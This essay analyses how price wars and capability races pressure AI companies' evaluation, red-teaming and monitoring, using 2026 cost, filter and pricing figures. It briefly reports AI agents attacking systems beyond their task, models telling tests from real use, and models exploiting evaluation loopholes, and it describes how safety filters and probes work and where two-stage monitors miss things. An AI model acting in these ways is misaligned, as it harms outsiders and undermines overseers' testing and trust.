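# Price competition and capability races as pressures on AI safety work

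## Two ways AI companies compete

AI companies compete in two main ways. In price competition, they win customers by charging less for comparable output. In a capability race, the company that first reaches a higher level of ability gets the main reward. Either can lead a company to cut back on checking that its models are safe, but for different reasons, so a rule that eases one pressure may not ease the other.

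Two events in autumn 2026 show the difference. *最高降50%，OpenAI、Anthropic同日降价推新模型* (吕, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that OpenAI released two cheaper versions of its flagship model on 22 September and Anthropic released a cheaper model about ninety minutes later. The companies were competing on price for business customers who had begun to watch their AI bills. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quoted him calling this "very substantial" among US companies "rarely more than a few months apart". He was judging the delay by how much of its lead the company could lose, as companies do in a capability race.

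### How a laboratory makes and sells a model

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which a computer uses to turn one piece of text into another. Training means finding those numbers. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the model, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the result, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones, and alternate this with tests until the model does what they want. Acquiring the resources to develop a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. This cost is fixed, meaning it is the same whether ten people or ten million later use the model.

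Inference happens after training, when the company's chips run the trained model to answer someone's question. Companies measure and bill this work in tokens, which are units of text about three quarters of an English word long. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) lists the launch price of Anthropic's September model, Claude Opus 5.5, as $4 per million tokens that a customer sends in and $20 per million that the model produces. A customer who sends a 7,500-word document, or about 10,000 tokens, and gets back a 750-word summary pays four cents for the document and two cents for the summary. The company's marginal cost is what it spends to supply one more unit, here usually a million more tokens, and consists largely of chip time and electricity.

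Anthropic took in $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.945 billion, or 55 cents of every dollar of revenue, on computing and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts computing and infrastructure spending for that quarter at nearly $10 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These totals do not separate the cost of answering customers (inference) from the cost of building the next model (training). The distinction matters because a company earns back its spending on inference at once, while its spending on training is a bet on a product that does not yet exist.

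### Evaluation, red-teaming and monitoring

Evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities or unwanted behaviour, and companies do most of it before release. For example, testers might check whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies could not rule this out and released their models with additional safeguards. So an evaluation can change how a model is released, or delay the release. Evaluation has also become harder because models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testers can miss a dangerous ability.

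In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a model do harm. They look for ways around its safeguards, whereas an evaluator may want to know what the model can do. Most red-teaming also happens before release, when the company can still fix a weakness before outsiders find it, though red-teamers can keep attacking a model for as long as it is on sale.

Monitoring means checking a model's inputs, outputs or actions while it is in use. A common form is a filter that reads each request and answer and blocks the harmful ones. When the model works as an agent, carrying out long tasks with tools such as a web browser, a monitor may also have to read the commands the model issues. Monitoring costs rise with the number of tokens sold because every request needs its own check, whereas a company can evaluate a model once and then sell any amount of its use at no further testing cost.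 A company's safety overhead is the whole burden of this work in money, computing power, time and lost usefulness.

### Why a company without rivals may still do too little

Even a company with no competitors would do some safety work, because it would lose customers if its model deleted their files. But some of the harm a model can do falls on people who neither bought nor sold it. Economists call this an externality because the price does not reflect it.

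In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives an example from the summer of 2026 that he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident (Hugging Face hosts AI models). A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast comes from the head of Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, although he adds that his company has had similar, less severe incidents. The owners of the attacked machines would bear such losses even if they had never paid to use AI.

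Suppose that another month of testing would cost a company $50 million and lower the expected harm from its model by $200 million, but that the company itself would bear only $20 million of that harm, through lawsuits and lost customers. If it considers only its own profit, the company will skip the test, even though the expected reduction in harm is four times the test's cost. More generally, such a company stops adding safety work once another dollar spent would save it less than a dollar, though that dollar might still save other people several.

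Courts can narrow the gap by making the company pay for harm to others, but they cannot always close it. Victims may be unable to trace the harm to its source, and no company can pay out more than it is worth. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's funds at $131 billion, which is less than the damage in Amodei's scenario; beyond that amount, the company would have to borrow or sell shares. A company's legal form may help a little. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its application to sell shares to the public, describes a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct materially affects. This duty lets directors consider harm to outsiders, but it does not set how much profit they should give up to prevent it.

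The shortfall therefore exists even without rivals. Two simplified economic models help explain how much each kind of rivalry adds to it. To isolate one pressure, each model leaves out most of what real companies do.

### The price model: the cheapest seller wins

In a commoditized market, AI companies' models are so alike that buyers do not care which one they use. Each company sets a price per million tokens, and buyers choose the cheapest. A company that charges a cent less than the rest gains all the customers, so companies undercut one another until the price is close to marginal cost. Each company also chooses how much to spend on each token. Spending less gives it room to undercut, and the threat it fears is a rival that can serve the same answer for less.

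A monitoring filter adds to the cost of every token. A company without rivals can pay for the filter out of profit, or raise its price slightly and keep most of its customers. A company that sells at cost has no profit to draw on and loses its customers if it raises the price. Unless those customers can see the filter and are willing to pay for it, the company has a reason to make the filter cheaper or drop it.

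The market of 2026 resembles this in some respects. Woolf, a programmer, finds new models hard to tell apart in use, and notes that developers can switch between them with a toggle in a coding tool. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the business-spending company Ramp, told Nolan for *What AI slowdown?* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic were in a price war that was making it harder for them to profit. In the third quarter, Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 11 per cent, so it kept eleven cents of each dollar of revenue after running costs. If it had charged a fifth less for the same sales and its costs had not changed, it would have lost nine cents for each of those dollars.

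But costs do change. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 was cheaper because it takes less computing to run, and a price cut that only passes on a saving doesn't squeeze margins. Buyers also cared about quality. On 22 September OpenAI released two cheaper models, and a week later it released a successor to one of them, GPT-6 Sol, which Woolf calls a dud. In a true commodity market, buyers would have chosen on price alone, and OpenAI would not have needed to replace a cheap model because it was poor.

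### The race model: the first to arrive wins

In a capability race, the companies' products differ, and the first company to reach a new level of ability can charge a high price until others catch up, because customers who need that ability can't buy it elsewhere. Companies that arrive later earn little. They therefore compete on timing, deciding when to start training, how long to test, and when to release. Testing for less time improves a company's chance of being first, and each company fears that a rival will release while its own model is still being tested. The profit or lead a company gives up by releasing later is its delay cost.

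In the invented example, a month of testing cost $50 million. If a month's lead is worth another $100 million, the same test costs a company in the race $150 million. Suppose a court were certain to make the company pay for half of the $200 million of harm that the test would prevent. A company without rivals would run the test, because spending $50 million would save it $100 million, but a company in the race would skip it, because the test would cost more than it saved. The filter, by contrast, matters little to the company in the race, because customers who can't find the ability elsewhere will pay slightly more.

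A delay hurts a company more when its rivals are close behind. According to a passage of Amodei's November essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, leading US companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models, and the gaps among the US companies are smaller still. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead but only an eighth of a twelve-month one. A delay also matters more when a company has more to gain from winning, and that gain could grow if it can use its newest model to build the next. In Mowshowitz's reading of the share filing, Anthropic's core business plan is to reach that point, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals if it does not. Prospectuses are full of warnings, so this one is weak evidence of how likely that outcome is, but it does describe the fear that drives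 the race model.

### Companies that face both at once

Every real AI company competes on both price and capability. In the first three days of September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released flagship models at the same list price, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and competed on what the models could do. Within three weeks they were undercutting each other with cheaper models. Even then, Anthropic published test results in which Opus 5.5 beat OpenAI's flagship on some measures.

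Competition can also encourage safety work. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, grants that commercial competition drives a "race to the bottom" but argues that a "Race to the Top" can counteract it. He writes that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a responsible practice, those companies soon take an interest in it. His evidence is his own experience of hiring, and he has an obvious stake in the conclusion. Still, the mechanism is plausible wherever staff or customers can see the safety work and care about it.

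The launch of Opus 5.5 shows how hard it is to infer causes from events. It was a move in a price war, yet Anthropic told Nolan that the model had gone through the company's most rigorous alignment testing so far (alignment is the effort to make a model behave as its developers intend), that outside groups had evaluated it, and that it had safeguards previously reserved for a more advanced model. The launch alone doesn't show whether the company would have done more safety work without the price war, more without the race, or less without either.

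The two models can help separate such causes. If a company drops a check that adds to the cost of every token but would not have delayed the release, price competition would explain the decision, while the race would not obviously do so. If it shortens a test that costs little money but takes a month, the race is the likelier motive. This suggests that price competition puts pressure mainly on monitoring, and the race mainly on evaluation and red-teaming before release. This division is a hypothesis, and the two pressures may overlap. Engineers need time to build a filter before release, so a company in a hurry may skimp on monitoring too, and a company that sells at cost may struggle to pay its evaluators.

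## What evaluation, red-teaming and monitoring cost

Safety overhead comes in four kinds: a fixed cost per release, a cost per token, calendar time before release, and lost usefulness. A safeguard makes the product less useful when it refuses a harmless request, slows an answer or passes a question to a weaker model. Most safety work involves several of these kinds at once.

| Safety work | Fixed cost per release | Cost per token | Calendar time before release | Lost usefulness |
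|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Computing, test design, expert pay | None | Days to weeks | None directly |
| Red-teaming | Fees and bounties | None | Days to weeks | None directly, though findings may lead to stricter filters |
| Monitoring | Building and tuning the filter | Running the filter on every request | Time to get the filter right | Wrongful refusals, slower answers, weaker substitutes |

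### The computing cost of monitoring

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on monitoring. Its Constitutional Classifiers are two small language models, one for requests and one for answers, that filter out material such as instructions for making a chemical weapon. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) found that these filters added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to answer requests. The system refused more than 95 per cent of automated attempts to extract such material with the filters on, compared with 14 per cent without them.

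The filters also turned away some honest users. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations on Anthropic's consumer service, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic notes that the increase was not statistically significant.

A year later Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, described a successor that needs much less computing. They first replaced the old pair with a single model that reads each answer together with the question that prompted it. This caught more but took about 50 per cent more computing. They then put a lighter model in front of it, which reads everything and passes on only what looks suspicious, about a tenth of the traffic. Its false alarms therefore lead to some extra checking but not straight to refusals. Together with newer models and better engineering, this cut the computing by a factor of 5.4.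 Finally, they replaced the lighter model with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the main model has already produced while writing its answer. The finished system takes about a fortieth of the computing that the single filter took.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the resulting overhead at roughly 1 per cent for traffic on one of its larger models, Claude Opus 4.0. Combining the published steps gives a similar figure of 0.9 per cent (23.7 per cent times 1.5, divided by 40). In a month of traffic on another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05 per cent of harmless queries.

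The one per cent figure covers only filters that detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A company that also wants to catch hacking, or an agent exceeding its instructions, needs further checks. The percentage also depends on the model being monitored, because a separate filter model that adds little to the cost of running a large model may add a much larger share to the cost of running a small, cheap one.

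OpenAI reports higher figures for Safety Reasoner, a tool that works through a written policy step by step before judging a piece of content. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says that safety reasoning took up to 16 per cent of total computing in some recent launches. If that total includes the safety reasoning itself, OpenAI spent up to 19 cents on it for every dollar of other computing. The company often starts a launch with strict policies and heavy use of safety reasoning, then adjusts both as it learns how people use the product, so 16 per cent is a peak rather than an average. To save money, it uses small, fast filters to select the content that Safety Reasoner examines.

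Agents add to the cost of monitoring. When OpenAI released its flagship GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it began checking for misaligned behaviour whenever the model used tools for outside customers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that this comes "with significant compute cost" but gives no figure. A similar monitor inside the company pages staff who can stop a task, so part of the internal cost is keeping people on call.

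Cheaper monitoring can also be weaker. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip for running language models, surveys how leading companies screen their traffic and concludes that nearly every design choice that saves time or computing loses something elsewhere. In a two-stage system, for example, the strong filter never checks what the cheap one misses. But the loss need not be large. Cunningham and colleagues' cheapest system was also the one in which their red-teamers found the fewest serious weaknesses per attempt. So a fall in monitoring cost doesn't by itself show whether a company has become more efficient or less careful.

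### What customers lose

Refusals can be rare on average and still fall mostly on one group of customers. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, at the time its most capable model for general use, with safeguards that passed requests on some topics to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. But the launch filter blocked almost every question about biology, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), so a patient who wanted help reading a laboratory result could be passed to the weaker model.

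Anthropic knowingly released the model with a crude filter so that it could sell the model for other uses while it refined the filter. Refining it first would have delayed the release by "weeks or months". Over several weeks, staff rewrote the filter's rules, consulted experts and retrained it. In August they reported that, in their tests, it diverted about 85 per cent fewer biology questions to a weaker model, though it still diverted questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design. In effect, the company avoided a delay by releasing a less useful model, then paid for staff time to recover some of the lost usefulness.

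A second safeguard on Fable 5, which restricted help with developing advanced AI models, involved a similar trade-off. At first, users could not see when it had taken effect. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one let the company ship quickly with few false alarms. Anthropic later called this the wrong choice and began to make the safeguard visible.

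A company can lose sales if its model becomes less useful. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests among AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of such interventions. This is one supplier's account of its customers, and nobody has published an estimate of how much revenue could be lost.

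Test scores give some idea of how large the loss can be for specialists. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the safeguards lowered Fable 5's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93 to 56 per cent, and its rank from second to ninety-fourth. The effect was very small on a broader test of agents' work. Fable 5 passed 22.8 per cent of the tasks it handled itself and 22.0 per cent of all tasks, including those its safeguards sent to Opus 4.8.

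*BioFirewall* (2026) found a similar spread among models. In a specialist exercise on screening biological sequences, Claude Sonnet 5 declined 37.6 per cent of the harmless items, Claude Opus 4.8 declined 6.6 per cent, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 declined none. But Haiku also declined none of the toxins, whereas the other two declined about four-fifths of them. A company can eliminate wrongful refusals if its model also stops refusing harmful requests.

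Safety checks can also slow down answers, and it is harder to put a price on the delay. OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner while the model is answering, so the user doesn't have to wait. The company can still step in if Safety Reasoner detects something unsafe, but the user may already have read part of the answer. Sharma and colleagues avoided most of the delay with an output filter that checked each token as the model produced it.

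### What evaluation and red-teaming cost in money

Running the tests is cheap by the standards of a large AI company. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as fixing a bug in a program, that a model attempts in many steps, using tools. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), a Princeton project, tested nine models on nine such benchmarks, making 21,730 attempts for about $40,000, or $1.84 each. Testing one agent on eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks costs a median of about $800 in fees, according to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026).

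Harder tests cost more to run. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts a single pass through a common programming benchmark at several hundred dollars, and the most expensive model on a related benchmark at more than $2,200. It notes that developers may repeat such runs dozens of times. One run of PaperBench, which requires an agent to reproduce twenty machine-learning papers from scratch, costs about $9,500, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026).

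Testers also need to repeat each test, because an agent may pass once and fail the next time. In one benchmark of customer-service tasks, the success rate fell from 60 per cent on a single run to 25 per cent when the agent had to succeed on all eight runs. Repeating the whole Princeton exercise eight times would cost about $320,000. That would strain a university's budget, but it is about 0.003 per cent of the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

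These benchmarks mostly measure ability rather than danger. Tests for danger use similar infrastructure but need more people, especially experts who can recognise a harmful answer. For one round of red-teaming, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 participants and offered up to $15,000 to anyone who found a general way past the filters. They estimate that participants worked about 4,700 hours, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400. At an assumed $100 an hour, that would be $470,000 of labour, although Anthropic paid by result and may have spent much less. Cunningham and colleagues report another 1,700 hours of red-teaming for the filters' successor.

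Some evaluations also need people as a standard of comparison. RE-Bench, a test of AI research skill by the evaluation organisation METR, compares models with human experts, who made 71 attempts at tasks lasting up to eight hours. An uplift trial measures how much better people do at a dangerous task, or a harmless stand-in for it, with the model's help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety document published with the model, classes uplift trials as "high-effort". It allows the company to skip them for models that do not advance the frontier, on the ground that they would be unlikely to change the assessment.

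Nobody publishes the full cost of evaluation, and the available estimates are rough and don't come from audited accounts. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, suggests that thorough and timely evaluation of new abilities may cost "on the order of millions of dollars per year". An Astral Codex Ten blog post, as reproduced on a wiki, gives guesses of $5 million a year for METR and $15 million for Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Its guess for OpenAI to replicate their work is $25 million, because companies pay higher salaries than nonprofits. The same post guesses that training GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion, at least a thousand times the OpenAI figure. These estimates would have to be wrong by a very wide margin for testing to be a large part of a leading company's budget.

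### How long testing takes

Companies are more open about how long outside testers had access to a model than about what the testing cost. The blogger miclchen collected the testing periods that companies and testers had stated in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, using Claude for the research and checking some entries by hand. METR spent three weeks on OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 and two weeks on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, examined GPT-5.5 for eight days in April 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 and three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Many system cards give no period, so these cases may not be typical. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists nine outside groups for one developer and puts the longest continuous access at two to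 three weeks.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that in one to three weeks, testers can usually apply existing tests and find obvious weaknesses. With more time, they can design tests for the particular model, fix any that fail and run them again. However, the developer has to assign staff to oversee the work and may have to delay the release. The model may also change so much in four weeks that the version being tested differs from the one on sale.

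Testing does not always delay a release by as long as the testing takes. The relevant delay is the time between the day a company could have released a model and the day it did. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Opus 5 in-house, and it usually tests several versions of a model while training is still under way. Some outside work isn't tied to a release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a month in which METR assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Such a review takes staff time but need not delay any product.

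A company can also delay its own use of a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that the model had to pass, and a period of restricted use, before staff could use it widely as a coding agent. OpenAI also paused internal work that did not meet the new safeguards. No customer was waiting for that work, but a company whose researchers rely on its newest model loses some of their output during such delays.

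### Two formulas and an invented company

The money a company spends on each unit of sales can be written as

c = c₀(1 + m) + F/Q

Here c is the full cost of supplying a million tokens, excluding training, and c₀ is the cost of serving them without monitoring. The monitoring overhead m is a fraction of c₀, so 5 per cent is 0.05. F is the evaluation bill for a period, including red-teaming, and Q is the number of tokens sold in that period, in millions.

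Waiting needs a separate formula:

delay cost = v × T

In the formula, v is the profit lost per month of delay, and T is the number of months that testing adds before release. Treating v as the same for every month is a simplification.

A hypothetical company illustrates the relative size of these costs. It sells 1,000 trillion tokens a month at $1 per million, for revenue of $1 billion, and spends $500 million serving them, or $0.50 per million. Monitoring adds 5 per cent to the serving cost, or $25 million a month. The company releases a new model every quarter, and each release requires $20 million of evaluation and one month of testing. A new model is worth $200 million a month in profit.

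Over a quarter the company sells 3,000 trillion tokens. Spread over those sales, the evaluation bill comes to two-thirds of a cent per million tokens, while monitoring costs two and a half cents. The unit cost is therefore

c = $0.50 × 1.05 + $0.0067 ≈ $0.532

and safety work makes up about 3.2 cents of it. Each quarter the company spends $75 million on monitoring and $20 million on evaluation, and gives up $200 million by waiting. More than two-thirds of the total is a cost that never appears in its accounts, because it is profit the company did not earn.

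That ranking depends on the assumptions, especially m. If m were 1 per cent, as with Anthropic's newer filters, monitoring would cost $15 million a quarter, less than evaluation. At 23.7 per cent, as with the older filters, it would cost about $356 million, more than waiting. Monitoring and waiting cost the same when m is 13.3 per cent, which is within the range of published figures. The evaluation bill would have to grow tenfold to match the cost of waiting. At $80 million a year, it is already more than three times Astral Codex Ten's estimate of OpenAI's spending on such work.

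Evaluation is a fixed cost, so smaller companies pay more for it per token. A rival with a tenth of the sales and the same evaluation bill would pay 6.7 cents per million tokens for evaluation, while its monitoring would still cost 2.5 cents.

Neither formula includes lost usefulness, which reduces sales or lowers the price. If wrongful refusals reduced the invented company's sales by 1 per cent, it would lose $10 million of revenue a month and save $5.25 million in serving and monitoring costs, so its monthly profit would fall by $4.75 million.

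### Which costs fall as models get cheaper

Monitoring gets cheaper as running models gets cheaper, because a filter is itself a model. If the invented company's serving and filter costs both halved, it would pay $12.5 million a month to monitor the same number of tokens, but the overhead m would still be 5 per cent. Anthropic cut its overhead from 23.7 to about 1 per cent mainly by redesigning the filter, and a company can't count on doing that twice. New duties, such as watching what agents do, raise the overhead.

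The computing for an evaluation gets cheaper only if the test stays the same, and tests keep growing. Researchers can rank models on older question-and-answer benchmarks with a hundredth or less of the original computing by keeping only the most informative questions. For agent benchmarks, Hugging Face reports only a two- to three-and-a-half-fold reduction, and it reports no general method for tests in which the agent has to train a model. According to the FAR.AI talk, a new ability is expensive to test when it first appears and becomes cheap to use soon afterwards. A company that evaluates the newest model therefore always tests while the price is high.

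Falling token prices do not make expert labour cheaper. Programs can replace some of that labour, and OpenAI now uses an automated red-teamer called GPT-Red to attack its own models. But people still have to decide what counts as dangerous and check that a result means what it seems to. The checking may take longer than it used to, because models increasingly exploit loopholes in evaluations, as Bengio and colleagues report.

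Among the costs of evaluation, waiting depends least on the price of tokens. More computers can shorten the time it takes to run tests. Kapoor and colleagues cut a round of testing from weeks to hours by running hundreds of machines at once. But more computers don't shorten the time an expert needs to devise a new test. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long. Cheaper computing also doesn't reduce v, the profit a company loses in each month of delay. That loss depends on what customers will pay for the new model and how soon a rival can offer the same.

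## Token prices and profit margins from 2020 to 2026

An AI company can pay for safety work more easily if its prices are well above its costs. Prices fell a long way between 2020 and 2026, but discussions often mix up three measures. The list price of the best model is what a company charges for its most capable product. The price of a fixed level of ability is the lowest price of any model that matches a set score on some test, such as GPT-4's score in 2023. The average price paid is what customers spend divided by the tokens they use. These measures can move very differently. For example, Anthropic's most capable generally available model cost $10 per million input tokens from June to October 2026, while one index of the average price paid fell by more than half between late May and October.

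### The list price of the best model

OpenAI charged $60 per million input tokens for GPT-3 when it opened the model to outside developers in June 2020, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), which compiles 62 prices that AI companies had set since then. GPT-4 cost $30 in March 2023. The price fell with several later models, to $10 for GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, $5 for GPT-4o in May 2024 and $2 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025.

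But by that time OpenAI also sold more capable models at much higher prices. In late 2024 it had introduced o1, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering, at a price of $15. A stronger version, o1-pro, cost $150. The price of the best model therefore went up as well as down. In September 2026 it was $10, a sixth of what GPT-3 had cost six years earlier. Du's headline figure of a 600-fold fall compares GPT-3 with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheap Google model that cost 10 cents in February 2025 and beat GPT-4 on most benchmarks.

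Du sorted the models into three price groups and fitted a curve of steady percentage decline to each:

P(t) = P₀e^(−λt)

Here P₀ is the starting price, t is time in years and λ is the rate of decline, so the price halves every ln 2/λ years. Prices halved every 1.10 years for models under 50 cents, every 1.55 years for those between 50 cents and $5, and every 3.59 years for those above $5. The curve for the most expensive group accounts for only 3 per cent of the variation in its prices, so those prices followed no steady trend. Part of the difference between the groups arises because a model that drops below $5 leaves the most expensive group, which limits how far prices in that group can fall.

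Du also looked for a date when the overall trend changed, using a Chow test, which checks whether two trends fit the data much better than one. The best candidate was 1 May 2024 (F = 5.74, p = 0.005). That month OpenAI released GPT-4o, and DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, entered the market with a model priced at 14 cents. OpenAI followed in July with GPT-4o mini at 15 cents. Du concludes that technology drove prices down before May 2024 and that competition drove them down faster afterwards.

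The evidence for this is fairly weak. Only 16 of the prices in the test come from before the break. Du also tried every possible date and kept the one with the highest score, which makes a chance result look more significant than it is. Even if the break is real, its cause can't be identified from prices alone. Du's measure of productivity doesn't solve this, because it compares a model's test scores with its price, so a company halving its profit margin would count as an advance in technology. The measure rose about fourfold during 2024 and then by less than 4 per cent over the following year, which looks more like one large drop in prices than a lasting change of pace.

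### The price of a fixed level of ability

The research group Epoch AI tracked the lowest price at which a buyer could match an older model's score on six benchmarks. On a set of PhD-level science questions, matching GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, 50 cents a year later and 12 cents in December 2024. (Epoch AI combines input and output prices, so its figure for GPT-4 is higher than Du's.) On the trend through these points, the price fell 40-fold per year. Across all the benchmarks and target scores, the annual fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold.

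The fastest rates come from short periods and few models. For example, the price of matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the science questions fell 33-fold in under eight months, from $6 in June 2024 to 18 cents in February 2025. The annual rate of about 260-fold assumes that this decline would have continued for a full year. Epoch AI cautions that the fastest declines are recent and may not last. Some of the milestones are also low. GPT-4 got 33 per cent of the science questions right, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four options, so a model can match that score and still be much less useful than GPT-4 at work.

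A price per token can also mislead because newer models often use many more tokens to answer the same question. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research group MIT FutureTech, therefore measured the cost of running a whole benchmark. It found that the price of a given score had fallen very fast in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering, but it warns that much of the progress at the top has come from models that cost more to run. A buyer who always wants the newest capabilities may therefore save nothing, even as last year's become much cheaper.

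### The average price customers pay

Two public indexes track average spending. Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, reports that Silicon Data's index, which weights prices by the volume of tokens sold, fell 54 per cent, from $2.07 per million tokens in late May 2026 to under a dollar in October. Ramp's index, which covers what businesses on its platform spend on OpenAI and Anthropic, fell 48 per cent, from a peak of $1.22 in late February to about 63 cents.

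These averages are far below the list prices of the leading models, mostly because of caching. A coding agent sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step. The company can store its earlier processing of that text, and it charges much less for tokens it can reuse. For Claude Opus 5.5, cached input costs 20 cents per million tokens, compared with $4 for new input and $20 for output. Suppose that 95 per cent of an agent's tokens are cached input, 4 per cent are new input and 1 per cent are output. A million tokens then cost

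0.95 × $0.20 + 0.04 × $4 + 0.01 × $20 = $0.55

Someone who uses the same model for short chats, with three-quarters new input and one-quarter output, pays $8. The average price can therefore fall when customers move from chats to agents, even if no company cuts its prices. Chris Clark, who co-founded OpenRouter, a platform for using many companies' models, told Phillips that this shift was one cause of the decline.

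The average also falls when customers move to cheaper models, and many did. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports that frontier models' share of usage on Ramp fell from about 53 per cent in early August to 45 per cent by September. Some companies had set defaults that steered staff away from the most expensive models. The top 1 per cent of spenders on Ramp cut their spending per employee by nearly 10 per cent in August.

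Revenue did not fall at first when tokens became cheaper, because customers used more of them. Then in August and September, Ramp customers' total spending on tokens stayed flat while their usage kept rising, which Ara Kharazian, Ramp's economist, said had not happened before. Woolf, however, cites data from Vercel, whose service passes developers' requests to many AI models, in which total spending was still rising even though the price per token had fallen to 43 per cent of its April level.

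### The price war of 2026

Much of the change in list prices came in three months. The table lists prices from Woolf's record in dollars per million tokens. The last column applies the hypothetical coding mix above (95 per cent cached input, 4 per cent new input, 1 per cent output), because a change in the cached price can matter more to an agent's user than a change in the headline price.

| Date (2026) | Model | Input | Output | Cached input | Coding mix |
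|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.0028 | 0.011 |
| June | Claude Fable 5 | 10 | 50 | 1.00 | 1.85 |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Luna | 1 | 6 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 30 June | Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 5 | 25 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna, new price | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.02 | 0.039 |
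| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol, discount | 4 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | 10 | 50 | 0.25 | 1.14 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 50 | 1.00 | 1.85 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.019 |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | 2 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.28 |

Prices fell first among the cheapest models. DeepSeek's V4 Flash became very popular after its release in April, and when OpenAI launched its small model, Luna, in June, the coding mix cost about 18 times as much on Luna as on V4 Flash. Five weeks later OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80 per cent. With the cut, OpenAI published a chart comparing models' quality with their cost per task, and Woolf points out that Luna would have lost to another DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, at the old price. By late September,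 Luna's successor cost less than twice what V4 Flash had cost in April.

DeepSeek put pressure on OpenAI without taking many American business customers. Only 3.6 per cent of businesses on Ramp used open-weight or Chinese models, according to Roytburg. But because anyone with the hardware can run an open-weight model, its price limits what other companies can charge for similar work. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told investors in September that Luna was now cheaper than some Chinese open-weight models. A price war among Chinese companies also put pressure on DeepSeek's prices.

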